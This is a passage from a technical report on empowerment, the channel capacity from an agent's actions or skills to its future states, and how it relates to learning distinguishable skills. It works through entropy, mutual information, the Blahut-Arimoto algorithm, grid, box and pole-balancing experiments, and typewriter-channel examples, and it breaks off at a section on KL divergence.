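# Empowerment and the learning of distinct skills

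## Background: agents, skills and information

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. It is defined as the capacity of the information channel from the agent's actions to what happens next. The idea of an agent acting in a world comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The units of measurement come from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have connected empowerment to the problem of getting an agent to learn distinct behaviours, or skills, when nobody has set it a task. A common argument is that an agent becomes more empowered by choosing evenly among many skills that lead to recognisably different results. This short argument involves several quantities that are easy to confuse.

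### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states s, each a complete situation of the agent and environment at one moment; a set of actions a; and transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), the chance of landing in state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Textbook versions add a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a process without a reward. States, actions and transitions are enough for studying control, since what an agent can bring about does not depend on which outcomes anyone values.

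A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Together with the transition probabilities it settles where the agent is likely to be at any later time. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write this as a recursion, which for finitely many states reads

dₜ(s') = Σₛ dₜ₋₁(s) Σₐ π(a|s) p(s'|s,a),

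where dₜ(s') is the probability of being in s' after t steps. Take a robot in a corridor, two cells away from a door, whose policy is always to step towards the door. Its wheels slip, so that a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. After one step it is in the middle cell with probability 0.8. After two it is at the door with probability 0.64, in the middle with probability 0.32 and still at the start with probability 0.04.

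This gives a separate distribution for every time step, and it is often handier to have a single distribution for "the future". The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does that job. In ordinary reinforcement learning a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now; with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value. Ji and colleagues put the same weights on states. For a fixed policy and starting state s₀, the occupancy is

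p(S₊ = s | s₀) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ p(sₜ = s | s₀), with t running over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the occupancy is a probability distribution. If the agent stops with probability 1 − γ at each time step, beginning with the first, the occupancy is the distribution of the state in which it stops.

Suppose the robot's wheels no longer slip and it stays at the door once it gets there. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 0.1 on the starting cell, 0.09 on the middle cell and 0.81 on the door. With γ = 0.5, the same behaviour gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The clock stops after an average of nine steps when γ = 0.9 and one step when γ = 0.5, so choosing γ means choosing how far ahead to look.

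### Skills

An agent can carry out one abstract decision through many small movements. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example "go to the door". Someone who decides to do this settles on a way of behaving, without deciding on each footstep. The footsteps follow from that way of behaving and from whatever obstacles are in the way.

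A policy can represent skills by taking a label z as an extra input, which makes it π(a|s,z). The agent picks a label, keeps it for a while, and acts according to the policy for that label. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses "skill" for the policy with its label held fixed. The skill distribution p(z|s) gives the probability that the agent picks label z in state s.

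Papers use different terms for this idea. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) defines an option as a label, a policy that depends on the label, and a special action that ends the option. The labels can be the numbers from 1 to n, the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, or vectors of real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. The 2022 survey by Aubret and colleagues starts from a goal, which has its own reward function, and calls the policy that pursues the goal a skill. These definitions differ mainly in what ends the behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues draw a skill at the start of each episode and keep it until the episode ends, whereas an option as Gregor and colleagues define it can end itself. The role is the same in each case, and this report uses "option", "goal" and "skill" for whatever the agent chooses when it decides how to behave for a while.

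Skills are useful because they shorten the chain of decisions. As Aubret and colleagues point out, an agent that can choose "go to the far right" may find a distant reward with a single exploratory choice, while an agent restricted to single steps has to find the whole sequence. Each skill has an occupancy, but the formalism allows two labels to have the same one, so an agent with a thousand labels may be able to do a thousand different things or only one. Information theory provides a way to tell these cases apart.

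### Entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much "choice" goes into the selection of an event when only the probabilities of the possible events are known. His answer is the entropy,

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is the average surprise of a random variable's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a certain outcome has none, an outcome with an even chance has one bit, and rarer outcomes have more. Papers on skill learning often use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

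Shannon's example has four letters with unequal probabilities. Here they can stand for four skills:

| Skill | Probability | Surprise in bits | Code word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Somebody who reports the agent's choices with the code words in the last column uses 1.75 binary digits per choice on average, and no code uses fewer. If the agent picked all four skills equally often, the entropy would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In general, n possibilities have an entropy of at most log₂ n, which they reach only when all are equally likely, and the entropy is zero only when one of them is certain. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on significance or importance, as Scarlett (2025) stresses in *CS5275 Lecture 8*. The entropy of a choice among skills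 is therefore the same whatever the skills do.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, after someone has learned another:

H(Y|X) = Σₓ p(x) H(Y|X = x).

The corridor now has a door at each end, and the robot has two skills, "go left" and "go right". Each skill brings the robot to the intended end with probability 0.9 and to the opposite end with probability 0.1. Even when the skill is known, the end state is uncertain, with an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. This entropy is the same for both skills, so H(S'|Z) is also 0.469 bits.

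Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, although a particular observation can. In Scarlett's example, an event has a 1% chance of occurring, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. An observation then raises that chance to 50%, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The notation can mislead because only the capital letter distinguishes H(Z|S), which is an average over states, from H(Z|s), which is the entropy of the agent's choice in the single state s.

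### Mutual information

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that the knowledge brings:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If the robot in the corridor chooses its two skills equally often, it reaches each end half the time, so the end state has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the skill is known, 0.469 bits of entropy remain. The mutual information between skill and end state is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

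That may seem low for skills that work nine times out of ten. Shannon dealt with the same problem in a telegraph that sends 1,000 equally likely binary symbols a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. That uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per symbol. Subtracting errors fails most clearly when noise makes every received symbol a coin toss. Half the symbols still match what was sent, so subtraction would give 500 bits a second for a line that conveys no information.

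Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that X tells as much about Y as Y tells about X. The proof takes two lines. The uncertainty about a pair, H(X,Y), is the uncertainty about one member plus whatever remains about the other once the first is known, and it does not matter which member comes first:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

Moving one term from each side to the other gives H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For a skill Z and a later state S', with the starting state fixed, this becomes

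I(Z;S') = H(S') − H(S'|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S').

An agent in a room has four skills and picks each with probability ¼. One skill always ends at the door, one at the window, and the other two at the desk. The mutual information between skill and end state is 1.5 bits whether we calculate it from the states or from the skills. The door and window each have probability ¼ and the desk has ½, so H(S') is 1.5 bits. The skill determines the end state, so H(S'|Z) is zero and H(S') − H(S'|Z) is 1.5 bits. For the skills, H(Z) is 2 bits. Half the time the agent ends at the desk, where two skills are equally likely, so H(Z|S') is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits and H(Z) − H(Z|S') is also 1.5 bits.

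In the first form, which is written in terms of states, mutual information is high when the agent ends up in many different places and each skill has a predictable result. In the second, which is written in terms of skills, it is high when the agent uses many skills and an observer can infer from the result which one it followed. Gregor and colleagues give both forms and prefer the second for learning. The first requires the overall distribution of end states, which takes a sum over all skills, whereas the second requires a guess at the skill from the end state, which an agent can train a model to make. The two forms are equal, but their individual terms can differ. In the room, H(Z) is 2 bits and H(S') is 1.5, so a claim about the variety of skills may not hold for the variety of outcomes.

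Entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed either H(Z) or H(S'). It is therefore at most the logarithm of the number of skills or of the number of possible end states, whichever is smaller.

### Channel capacity

A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities p(y|x). The telegraph line is one, and so is the corridor, with the skill as input and the end state as output. The channel leaves open how often each input occurs, and mutual information depends on that too. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case:

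C = max I(X;Y), where the maximum runs over all input distributions p(x).

In the corridor, an even choice between the skills gave 0.531 bits of mutual information. If the robot chose "go right" nine times out of ten, it would end at the right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of the end state would fall to 0.680 bits, and the mutual information to 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The skills would be as reliable as before, but the end state would provide less information about the skill because it would be easier to predict beforehand. The even choice maximizes the mutual information here because both skills fail equally often and in mirrored ways, so the capacity is 0.531 bits. Some other channels reach their capacity only with an uneven input.

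Shannon proved that at any rate below a channel's capacity, suitable codes make errors as rare as one likes, and that at any rate above it no code can. Repeating each digit also reduces errors, but the speed falls towards zero as the reliability approaches perfection. With errors in one digit out of ten, sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote raises the chance of a correct digit from 0.9 to 0.972, at a third of the speed. Sending it seven times raises the chance to about 0.997, at a seventh of the speed. The capacity of this channel is 0.531, so suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes with fewer than two transmitted digits per message digit, though they may have to run over blocks of thousands of digits.

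### Intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, without being given a task. Aubret and colleagues illustrate intrinsic motivation with a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, and extrinsic motivation with one who does it for the grade. Intrinsic rewards are useful partly because task rewards can be rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores only after a long and specific series of moves, so an agent that tries actions at random may never receive a reward to learn from. Task rewards can also require a lot of human effort, when a person has to judge each attempt, and can be hard to specify in a way that elicits the intended behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues add that in an unfamiliar environment it may not be clear which tasks an agent should be able to learn. With intrinsic rewards, an agent can learn behaviour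 before anyone has chosen its tasks, and later use that behaviour for several of them.

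## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to outcomes

The designer of an adaptive machine must decide which situations it should prefer, usually by writing a utility function, which scores each situation. A new machine or task generally needs a new function. Animals manage without a designer to make this choice. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv doubted that natural selection alone could explain this, since a single wrong action can kill an animal and populations are often small. They suggested that some quantity guides organisms before selection acts on them. They wanted this quantity to be local, so that an organism gets feedback from its near future without knowing the whole world, and universal, so that one formula covers every species.

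They found a candidate by comparing familiar signs of success. A bacterium does well where there is sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank, and a person with money in the bank. All three can then do more things. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and learned to keep it high. But a count of actions is a poor measure in general, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity deals with both problems.

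### The definition

Let Aⁿ be a sequence of n actions and S' the state after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S' | s), where the maximum runs over all distributions p(aⁿ).

The agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance, so its behaviour is open-loop, but the channel's inputs can also be skills that react to events along the way. The maximum describes what the agent could do from s. The agent need not pick its actions from the maximizing distribution, so this quantity is also called potential empowerment, as opposed to the effective empowerment that a particular set of skills achieves.

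In the original definition, the channel ends at the agent's sensors, so S' is a sensor reading. Klyubin and colleagues needed a standard for when two results count as different, and they chose the agent's own perception. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for someone who only looks at the page, but different results for someone who also feels their hands move. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives any consequence, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices the firing.

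*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives a very small example of the same thing. One site in a lattice can flip its spin between up and down. If its neighbours lean one way, a flip reverses the site's sensory reading, so the site has 1 bit of empowerment. If the neighbours are evenly balanced, the reading is zero whether or not the site flips, so the site has zero empowerment even though it can still flip its spin.

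When the sensors show the full state, the sensor and state versions of empowerment are the same. The calculations below are for this case unless a sensor is mentioned.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, empowerment is E(s) = log₂ R, where R is the number of states the agent can reach. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S'|Aⁿ) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S'). This entropy has a maximum of log₂ R, which it reaches when the R states are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by choosing one sequence for each reachable state and giving each of those sequences probability 1/R.

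Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, applied this to an infinite square grid. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, and these end in 13 cells. The diagram gives the number of sequences that end in each cell, with the starting cell in the middle:

```
. . 1 . .
. 2 2 2 .
1 2 5 2 1
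. 2 2 2 .
. . 1 . .
```

The agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In general, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In the corner of a walled grid, it can reach only one quarter of the diamond, edges included. This quarter contains 6 cells, so the two-step empowerment there is 2.58 bits.

The diagram also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent chose all 25 sequences equally often, it would end up back at the start a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits instead of 3.70. The gap can be much wider. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing all the actions equally often gives about 0.08 bits, which would suggest that the agent has almost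 no influence. The capacity is 1 bit, as it should be for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

### Noise

Suppose the agent takes a single step in the open grid, but its controls are now unreliable. With probability 0.8 its chosen action works, and otherwise one of the five actions happens at random. The intended outcome then has probability 0.84 and each of the other four has probability 0.04. Even when the action is known, 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain. The noise affects all five actions in the same way, so choosing each equally often achieves the capacity. That capacity is log₂ 5 − 0.95 = 1.37 bits, compared with 2.32 bits without noise, and is about what 2.6 perfectly reliable options would give.

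If the action has no effect and the result is always random, the agent still visits all five cells equally often. H(S') is still 2.32 bits, but H(S'|A) is also 2.32 bits, so the empowerment is zero. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) distinguishes two components of empowerment, the variety of outcomes and their controllability. Here the outcomes are as varied as before, but the agent has no control over them.

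An agent can also lose options by entering a trap. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states and two actions, where the agent cannot leave state 3. Empowerment in state 3 is zero for any number of steps. From state 2, the two actions lead to different states, so the one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and most of them end in the trap. If the agent chose all 32 equally often, the mutual information would be equivalent to only 1.14 distinguishable outcomes. The capacity is still equivalent to 2, because the maximizing distribution gives little weight to the many sequences that end in the same state.

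### Computing the capacity

With noise, counting no longer works, and computing empowerment requires searching for the best distribution over action sequences. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. For a given state s, it runs as follows.

1. Start with an even distribution p(a) over the sequences. Other starting points also work, as long as no sequence has probability zero.
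2. Compute how often each later state occurs overall: p(s') = Σₐ p(a) p(s'|a).
3. For each sequence, compute how much its own outcomes differ from that overall distribution: d(a) = Σₛ' p(s'|a) log₂ [p(s'|a) / p(s')].
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate Σₐ p(a) d(a) hardly changes any more.

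Step 4 shifts probability toward sequences with distinctive results and away from those whose results resemble the results of other sequences. Take a robot with two actions: "stay", which always leaves it in place, and "step", which moves it to a new place half the time. If the robot chooses each action with probability 0.5, it ends up in the new place a quarter of the time. Then d is 0.415 bits for "stay" and 0.208 bits for "step", and the estimate is their average, 0.311 bits. The first update lowers the probability of "step" to 0.464, and the second lowers it to 0.441. The probability settles at 0.4, where d is 0.322 bits for both actions. Further updates change nothing, and the capacity is 0.322 bits. The channel reaches this capacity only when the robot chooses "stay" more often than "step", because half of its attempts to step also leave it in place.

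The algorithm is hard to scale because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly 9.8 million, and the algorithm requires the probability of every later state for each one. When states are continuous, the sum in step 3 becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues estimated by sampling outcomes. The number of operations per round then grows with the square of the number of sequences. They used 200 samples per sequence, so even 125 sequences require about three million operations per round for a single state.

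The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have. In one set of tests, Jung and colleagues had their agent learn a statistical model from its own experience. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) treats exact calculation as intractable in environments with many dimensions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes one shortcut, which is to keep only the few short action sequences that contribute most, extend each from the point where it ends, and prune again. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* lists later methods that use tree search or train neural networks on a bound for the mutual information.

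### How far ahead the agent looks

A state has no single empowerment value until someone picks a horizon. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment over a maze of 10 × 10 cells at four horizons. Movement was deterministic, so the values convert directly into numbers of reachable cells:

| Steps | Range in bits | Reachable cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
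| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

At one step, only walls next to the agent matter, so a tiny closed room can give as much empowerment as an open field. At ten steps, the cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so the agent could have found the central places from a local calculation. Ji and colleagues, who weight the future with a discount factor instead of cutting it off, also find that empowerment is highest at the centre of an open grid. When they add walls to an 8 × 8 grid, the gaps in the walls have high values.

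It is an open question how far this link between local options and global position extends. Salge and colleagues point out that it cannot hold everywhere, because the world may be quite different just beyond the horizon. A very long horizon does not solve the problem either, because with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other, and empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

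### What the agent can sense

The other 2005 experiment in the same paper put a box in the open grid and compared four cases. Klyubin and colleagues varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position as well as its own. They then calculated five-step empowerment for the cells around the box:

| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
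| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

An unobstructed agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box cuts this to as few as 58 cells, whether or not the agent can sense it, since the box's position never changes. A pushable box that the agent can sense raises the number of outcomes to about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions at the best starting cell, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box, it can distinguish only 61 outcomes, although it moves the box exactly as before. The formula is the same in all four cases and has no term that favors boxes.

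The number of readings a sensor can give also limits empowerment. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a sensor with at most 20 possible readings for an agent near a signal source. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so its empowerment would be 5.36 bits if it could tell them all apart. At the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for 20 readings. A sensor that recorded every past action would make all action sequences distinguishable, and empowerment would again be the same everywhere.

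Continuous states require a choice of resolution. A slight change in a motor's push changes the resulting position, so with perfect sensors and no noise, nearly every action sequence has its own outcome and empowerment would be at its maximum almost everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add artificial noise to represent the limited precision of a real body. With too little noise, all the outcomes count as different, and with too much, they become indistinguishable. Jung and colleagues had no principled way to choose the amount, so they set it for each task by trial and error.

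### Balancing a pole

Agents that acted on empowerment values produced more striking early results than the mazes and boxes, which show only which states have high values. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top, a classic problem in control engineering. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For each starting state, they took all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, sorted the pole's final angles into 101 bins, and computed the capacity. If the pole started at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero, because from there the pole falls whatever the agent does.

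The agent then acted greedily, choosing at each moment the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. This balanced the pole, although the agent had no reward for balancing. Empowerment is slightly higher, by 0.07 bits, when the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical than when it is at rest upright. The agent could not bring the system into such states by its own pushes, so it kept the pole upright instead.

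Jung and colleagues gave the agent a harder version, in which the pendulum starts by hanging straight down and the motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Guided by three-step empowerment, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced in a 20-second run. Its behaviour was nearly the same as the optimal behaviour that Jung and colleagues computed for the explicit goal of reaching the upright position as fast as possible and staying there.

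These are real successes for a method with no reward function, but they still depended partly on the designers' knowledge of the task. For every system, Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that achieved the desired effect. Someone who didn't know what the pendulum was supposed to do couldn't have told when to stop adjusting the horizon. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing up into a handstand, they also gave the agent a special action that ran a conventional balancing controller near the upright position. The tasks also suit empowerment unusually well, because a fallen pole can do little, so keeping options open is nearly the same as staying upright.

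### Is this control?

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as the control or influence that an agent has and can perceive. This description fits because empowerment is zero when actions make no difference, falls when their effects become unreliable, and does not rise just because the world is eventful. It is also higher in places where an agent can do something new. In a simulated taxi world, Jung and colleagues found higher three-step empowerment around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car. A taxi driver has to visit both places, but the calculation used only the transition probabilities.

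Empowerment does not measure whether anyone wants the outcomes. An agent with ten steps can get up to 10 bits from ten light switches, but only one bit from a lever that stops a flood. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this in 2005. If an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash and see it, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were otherwise useful. Salge and colleagues conclude that an agent maximizing empowerment will not seek out a goal state that offers few options.

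Klyubin and colleagues have a partial answer to this. Suppose the aim is to let the pole fall to the right. An agent that keeps the pole upright is working against that aim, but it can let the pole fall as soon as it is asked, while an agent whose pole has fallen cannot set it upright on request. A state of high empowerment is therefore a reasonable place to start when the goal is not yet known. The argument supports staying in such a state only until the agent learns the goal.

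Capacity also doesn't measure how reliably an agent can produce a particular result. Imagine two machines with two buttons each. On the first, one button gives red and the other gives green. On the second, one button gives red or green at random and the other gives blue or yellow at random. Both machines have a capacity of exactly 1 bit, because an observer can always tell from the result which button the agent pressed. But a person who wants red can get it every time from the first machine and only half the time from the second. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead starts from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, so the chance of getting red matters directly.

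Empowerment also leaves out whether the agent knows how to use the channel. In a cockpit full of unlabelled switches, a novice and a pilot have the same channel, and the same capacity if their senses are equally good, but only the pilot knows how to use it. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on how well the agent models the world.

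Survival was the original motive for empowerment. A dead animal's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that maximizes empowerment has a reason to avoid death, but only if the danger lies within its horizon. Similarly, a predator that chases its prey uses time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short run. The chase raises its empowerment only over a horizon long enough to include the extra life that the meal makes possible. There is little evidence that living things follow a rule of maximizing empowerment. Salge and colleagues do not regard the existing work as conclusive for any of the biological hypotheses. Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that organisms measure and maximize empowerment directly, and suggest that evolution may have condensed something like it into drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain.

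## Empowerment and the number of skills that can be told apart

When the channel's inputs are skills instead of fixed action sequences, the empowerment of a starting state s₀ is

E(s₀) = max I(Z; S₊ | s₀), where the maximum runs over the policies π(a|s,z) and the skill distribution p(z|s₀).

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) calls this kind of channel a skill channel. Ji and colleagues draw the output S₊ from the skill's discounted occupancy, so S₊ is the state at a random time whose distribution depends on the discount factor.

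### Skills that react

Suppose a lift takes the agent to one of two landings at random. On one landing, the left door leads to a red room and the right door to a blue room. On the other, the doors are swapped. If the agent commits in advance to either "ride, then go left" or "ride, then go right", it ends up in each room half the time, so the capacity over fixed sequences is zero. With a closed-loop skill, the agent can choose the door after seeing the landing, so "go to the red room" and "go to the blue room" both succeed every time, and the capacity is 1 bit.

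If skills may also depend on the number of steps taken, they can reproduce any fixed sequence of actions by ignoring the states. The capacity over such skills is therefore at least as high as the capacity over action sequences with the same horizon. The two are equal in a deterministic world, because the starting state and the actions already determine every later state.

Gregor and colleagues built a grid world in which this difference changes where an empowered agent would go. A narrow corridor opens into a square coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of the colour of its cell. For sequences of one to six actions, the exact open-loop empowerment in the square is low and falls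 as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximized it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks at each cell can cross the square safely, and Gregor and colleagues argue that its empowerment there grows with the length of its skills.

They also trained agents of both kinds in ordinary grids where a random push follows every step. The last two columns give the approximate number of different states that each agent could reach:

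| Grid | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, size 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These are estimates from trained agents, not exact capacities, so some of the gap may come from how well each agent learned. But the gap is in the direction we would expect from the lift example, because pushes add up over a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop skill can correct for each one.

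### From bits to a number of skills

If no two of an agent's K skills can end in the same state, the end state identifies the skill, so H(Z|S') is zero and the mutual information equals H(Z). This is log₂ K bits if the agent picks each skill equally often. Each skill's end state can still be random. For example, if an agent picks equally often among eight skills that each end in a random room of a different wing of a building, the mutual information is 3 bits, however many rooms the wings have.

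With a discounted future the value is slightly lower. Ji and colleagues consider a start state from which every skill moves the agent at once to one of K absorbing states, which can stand for rooms without an exit. The occupancy of skill z is 1 − γ on the start state and γ on room z. An observer who finds the agent in a room knows the skill, while one who finds it at the start has learned nothing. The remaining uncertainty is therefore (1 − γ) log₂ K, and

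E = log₂ K − (1 − γ) log₂ K = γ log₂ K.

Eight rooms give 2.7 bits when γ = 0.9 and 1.5 bits when γ = 0.5. The factor γ appears because this occupancy counts the starting moment as part of the future. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) starts counting one step later, so the same rooms give the full log₂ K, which is 3 bits.

The longer the skills share a path at the start, the fewer bits they carry. If the rooms lie d moves away along a single passage, and every skill leads straight through it, the K skills carry γᵈ log₂ K bits. With γ = 0.9 and five moves, that is 59 per cent of log₂ K.

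Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment in bits gives a count that can be called the effective number of skills. If empowerment is in nats, the base is e, which is how Gregor and colleagues calculated the numbers in the table above. In another of their experiments, the agent sees images of two handwritten digits and can raise or lower either digit by one, after which the environment shows a random image of the new digit. There are 60,000² possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits. With ten actions, the trained agent reached 4.6 nats, or an effective number of 99.5. This is close to the number of digit pairs because the images fall into 100 groups that don't overlap.

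*Hierarchical Empowerment* describes mutual information as the number of distinct skills an agent can execute. Bastankhah and colleagues describe empowerment as the maximum number of distinguishable behaviours, meaning behaviours that reliably lead to different states. That description is no longer exact when outcomes overlap.

### Five skills in a ring

Take five cells in a ring, numbered 0 to 4, and five skills. Skill 0 lands in cell 0 or cell 1, each half the time. Skill 1 lands in cell 1 or cell 2, and so on round to skill 4, which lands in cell 4 or cell 0. Even when the observer knows the skill, 1 bit of uncertainty about the cell remains. The entropy of the cell is at most log₂ 5, and an even choice of skills achieves this. The capacity is therefore

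log₂ 5 − 1 = log₂(5/2) = 1.32 bits.

Information theorists call this a typewriter channel, after a machine that sometimes prints the neighbouring letter. *Bounds on the reliability of typewriter channels* (2017) gives the general formula. In this case, the effective number of skills is 2.5.

An observer who sees one landing can always tell skill 0 from skill 2, because skill 0 leads to cell 0 or 1 and skill 2 leads to cell 2 or 3. Any three of the five skills include two neighbours, which share a cell, so at most two skills can be told apart without error from one landing. If the agent adds skill 3 to skills 0 and 2 and uses the three equally often, the observer's best guess is right five times out of six. If it uses all five equally often, the best guess is right half the time.

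Two trials allow something better than using the two safe skills twice, which would give four distinguishable plans. The agent can choose among five pairs of skills:

(0,0), (1,2), (2,4), (3,1), (4,3).

For example, skills 0 and 1 are easy to confuse, but the pairs that begin with them have 0 and 2 as their second skills, which are not easy to confuse. If the first skills of any two pairs on the list are neighbours, their second skills are not. *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity* (2026) presents this as the simplest case in which planning several uses together works better than planning each use separately. Five plans in two trials amount to √5, or about 2.24, per trial. Shannon found this value, and László Lovász proved more than twenty years later that longer plans cannot improve on it.

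The remaining gap between 2.24 and 2.5 comes from allowing errors. Suppose the agent runs a skill from the same start state many times, and the observer knows beforehand which sequences of skills the agent might follow. By Shannon's theorem, the number of distinguishable sequences can grow by a factor of almost 2.5 with each trial while the chance of confusing them becomes arbitrarily small. Over a hundred trials, a factor of 2.5 would give about 2¹³² sequences. The theorem applies to long runs of independent trials from the same state, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts only once in a situation to which it won't return.

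The gap can be much larger than in the ring. If the agent can choose among 1,024 rooms and γ = 0.5, the empowerment is 5 bits, so the effective number of skills is 32. Half the time, the observer finds the agent in a room and can identify its skill from all 1,024. The other half, the agent is still at the start and the observer learns nothing. Since this can happen with any skill, no two skills can be distinguished with certainty from one observation. The figure of 32 summarizes the average information and does not correspond to a particular set of 32 skills.

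Perfect distinguishability is often too strict a standard, though. As *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (2011) points out, the error-free rate depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If each skill in the ring slipped into the next cell once in a hundred trials, the error-free numbers would still be 2 for one trial and 2.24 for many. But the effective number would rise to 4.7, and an observer who guessed among all five skills would be right 99 per cent of the time. The capacity is then a much better measure of what the agent can do. The two standards agree when there are six cells and six skills that slip half the time. The capacity is log₂ 3, and taking every other skill gives three that never overlap.

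### Empowerment as a radius

Capacity also has a geometric form, which uses a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)].

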